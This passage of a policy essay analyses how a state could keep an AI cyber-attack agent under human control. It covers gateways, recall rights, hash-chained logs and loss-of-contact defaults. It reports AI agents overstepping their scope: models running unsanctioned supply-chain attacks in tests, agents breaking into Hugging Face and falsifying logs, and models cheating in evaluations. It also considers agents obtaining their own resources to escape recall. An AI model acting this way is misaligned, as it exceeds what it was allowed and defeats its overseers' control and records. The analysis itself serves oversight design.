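Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested that second possibility in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, which AISI published in September 2026. They gave models a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection appeared to be open. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model interacted with, so nobody was harmed, and the researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net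 Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 made no such attacks, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in five runs would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.292)^5 \approx 82\%, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.063)^5 \approx 28\%$$

for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol respectively. Neither figure is a forecast for a military system. The runs weren't independent, because the researchers ran each scenario five times. If the same 29% of scenarios had set GPT-6 Astra off every time, five runs of one scenario would have had a 29% chance of including an attack, and repeating the scenario would have added nothing. The researchers had also asked for scenarios that were likely to provoke this behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

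A military system would have different training and permissions and, in state A, a gateway, so its rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because some of AISI's runs ended before the model had finished its attempt, and a model trained to attack may hesitate less.

When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing. A's order should contain that sentence, and its engineers should still expect the model to ignore it occasionally. AISI had left a similar gap in an earlier test of its own. OpenAI reported that the instructions for that test named the networks in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use a live internet connection, and that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions.

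In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs, and it always received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Souly and colleagues found that it treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. State A's gateway should therefore explicitly refuse every request for wider scope until the approvers have signed.

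According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models went beyond their scope during a safety exercise in July 2026. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. They were pursuing a narrow test objective, not trying to harm the company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. State A might likewise first hear about an overrun from B.

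Smaller violations are common. In July AISI said every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Watching the system while it runs

Army Cyber Command supervises its AI agents closely. It began in April 2026 with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since started planning a whole protection team of them. General Eubank, its commander, said that each team of agents "checks in with the human team daily", and that people check the work and retrain the agents if necessary. MeriTalk reported that the command plans to let the agents do more alone as they prove reliable. A related Army project, Griffin, is meant to respond to intruders automatically within limits that a human operator sets.

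Widening an agent's freedom step by step is sensible, as long as success at one task isn't treated as evidence about a very different one. Six months of faultless network mapping is little evidence of how an agent will behave when it can switch things off. The command hasn't published the standard an agent must meet. A daily check is also far too slow for a six-hour power cut.

Even a person who watches continuously can't read everything an agent processes. In AISI's December test, a typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours and used about 73 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes, according to Help Net Security. If only a tenth of that was new text, at three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 365 hours, or nine working weeks, to read it. Davidovic expects that any real-time oversight of such agents will have to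 use another AI, which then has to interpret events itself.

State A can reduce its dependence on that second AI. Simple software on the gateway can raise an alarm for anything countable, such as a command to a new machine or an unusual number of commands per minute. An AI monitor can read the rest and pass doubtful cases to a person. The monitor should be a different model from the one it watches, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

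States are already tempted to leave people out of their operations. According to Just Security, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code software against about thirty targets and automated 80 to 90% of the operation.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers future systems that could conduct operations by themselves at the level of sophisticated criminal groups, and possibly of intelligence agencies. Operators might lose control of such a system because it pursues something other than its task, because an enemy takes it over, or because many agents fail together. In its summary of the report, IAPS calls a lasting loss of control a "tail risk", meaning unlikely but very serious.

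The institute has also analysed how such agents could obtain the computing power and money to keep themselves running. Recall works only while the system needs something that A controls, so an agent that rented its own servers with stolen money could ignore the order to stop. No public case is known, but the possibility is a strong reason to keep the model on A's hardware.

### What tamper-proof logs add

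The August proposal in Just Security would require tamper-proof logs and have the government tell congressional committees whenever an AI cyber operation exceeds its limits. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify records, which shows why a monitored system shouldn't be able to edit its own log. In state A, the gateway should write the log.

One common method puts a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next. If *e* is an entry, *h* its fingerprint and *H* the function that computes fingerprints, then

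$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Altering the command recorded at 2:14 a.m. changes the fingerprint of that entry and every later one. A dishonest custodian could recompute them all to hide the change, so the gateway should send its latest fingerprint every minute to the retired judge and the opposition's legislator. The fingerprints reveal nothing secret, but the two can later use them to check whether the log they receive is the original.

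Investigators could then work out whether the order was too broad, whether the AI disobeyed it, or whether a person changed the limits during the night. The log alone wouldn't show what happened to the power, and the gateway won't record anything the AI did through a route that bypassed it.

A log doesn't stop an attack. After AISI's test, Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the firm Secure, advised companies to watch agents live and stop out-of-scope actions "as they happen, not find them in the logs later", according to SecurityBrief UK.

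### If the system loses contact

State A has to decide beforehand what the system does when it can't reach the people in charge of it. It may lose contact because a cable failed, B's engineers disconnected a network, or a faction seized A's control room.

The military argument for continuing without contact is that if the system stops whenever it loses contact, B can end any attack by cutting the link, and pilots who expected the radars to be down may fly into range of working ones. Nuclear forces use both defaults, continuing and stopping. Nobody can call back an American ballistic missile after launch. Bombers could take off on a warning, but under a procedure from the late 1950s their crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on, so a crew whose radio failed would not attack.

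Stopping when contact is lost is the better default for a planned power cut, since A can survive without the attack and can't correct an error it doesn't know about. If the model runs on A's hardware, stopping is almost automatic, because a broken link also blocks the model's commands. For a raid with aircraft in the air, the approvers could agree in advance that the system may finish one named step without contact.

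The order must also define what stopping means. If the AI opens breaker 14 and then loses contact, the headquarters stays without power. Closing the breaker automatically could endanger any of B's repair crews working on the line. After losing contact, the system should therefore make no further changes, and A should have another way to tell B's operator which breaker to close.

The gateway can enforce the rule by issuing short-term permissions that expire unless a person renews them. With 15-minute permissions, a six-hour operation needs 23 renewals. If each renewal has an independent 1% chance of failing because of a routine technical fault, about 21% of sound operations will end early. Hourly permissions reduce that to 5%, but a system that has gone wrong could continue for up to an hour.

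### One person to stop what several started

Several people must approve the attack because a wrongful attack is usually worse than a missed one. The same reasoning favours letting any one of them stop the attack. Rocket launches work roughly this way. Many controllers must report that they are ready before lift-off, but one safety officer can destroy the rocket if it veers towards a town.

Suppose five people are watching, and each independently has an even chance of noticing an overrun in time. If any one of them can stop the system, they will stop about 97% of overruns. If three must agree, they will stop only half. But letting one person stop the system also causes more false alarms. If each person has a 2% chance of stopping a sound operation by mistake, almost 10% of sound operations will be stopped, whereas three people would almost never make that mistake together.

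In state A, the leader, each approver, the independent official on call and the operator on shift should each have the authority to recall the AI. The stop control should close the gateway instead of sending the model an instruction to stop, since the model itself may have failed. Restarting should take as many signatures as starting did, or the leader could overrule whoever objected.

B's spies could protect B from the attack by recruiting just one of these people. A can tolerate that risk for a planned blackout. The risk is more dangerous during a raid, because a bribed or panicking official could leave A's own pilots exposed by recalling the AI. For those hours, the approvers might limit the right of recall to a few people in the control room.

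### What a stop command can't undo

Recalling the AI stops it from issuing commands, but some effects of its earlier commands continue. Closing a breaker to restore power won't revive a patient whose ventilator battery ran out, or repair a transformer that burned out when the load shifted. NotPetya demanded a ransom like ordinary extortion software but left no working way to recover the files, so its creators couldn't have helped their victims even if they had wanted to.

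A also can't recall what B has learned. B's engineers may keep a copy of the tools and use them against A or somebody else. NotPetya spread partly through a hacking tool that the NSA had reportedly developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published two months earlier. A's stop control can't stop missiles that B has already fired in reply.

Recall is therefore most useful before the first harmful command. A could divide the operation into stages, pause before any step that it can't reverse, and require a person to confirm that the previous step had only the expected effect. An attack too fast for such pauses needs much narrower limits from the start.

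### How state B might read an overrun

B's leaders can't see A's order, so if A means to cut power to one headquarters and accidentally cuts it to a second region too, they see two outages and have to guess what comes next.

Suppose B at first puts the chance of a wide attack at 10% and of a limited one at 90%. A second region would go dark in 90% of wide attacks, and by accident in 20% of limited ones. After the second outage, the chance of a wide attack is

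$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

These figures are invented, but they show how one accident can more than triple B's estimate without anyone in B reasoning badly. If B's engineers have found other footholds, the estimate will rise further.

The danger is greatest if B has nuclear weapons, because the air defence headquarters may also pass on warnings of a nuclear strike. B could mistake the headquarters' silence for the start of such a strike. IAPS lists accidental escalation from cyber operations to nuclear ones as its other tail risk. A's approvers should ask what else the headquarters does before they agree to take it offline.

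A warning could help. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for incidents involving super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed it the next day, using "AI" instead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel was meant to let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

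Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

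His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. State A's overrun would be hard to classify, since A meant to attack but not to hit the second region. To explain the accident, A's leader would have to admit the attack, which is hard for a government that chose the method for its deniability. B would also have reason to suspect that the explanation was a trick to delay its response.

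The message also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. A channel that two governments have used for small incidents is less likely to fail that way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for building that habit early.

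If A and B had such a channel, A could report that it had stopped the system, name the breaker that B should close and say which lines it had never meant to affect. B would have little reason to believe this at first, though it could check the breaker within minutes. A could also use an extract from its log to prove that the order covered only one site, if a third country had held the fingerprints since before the attack. The extract would reveal part of A's method, but B's engineers would already be searching for the foothold.
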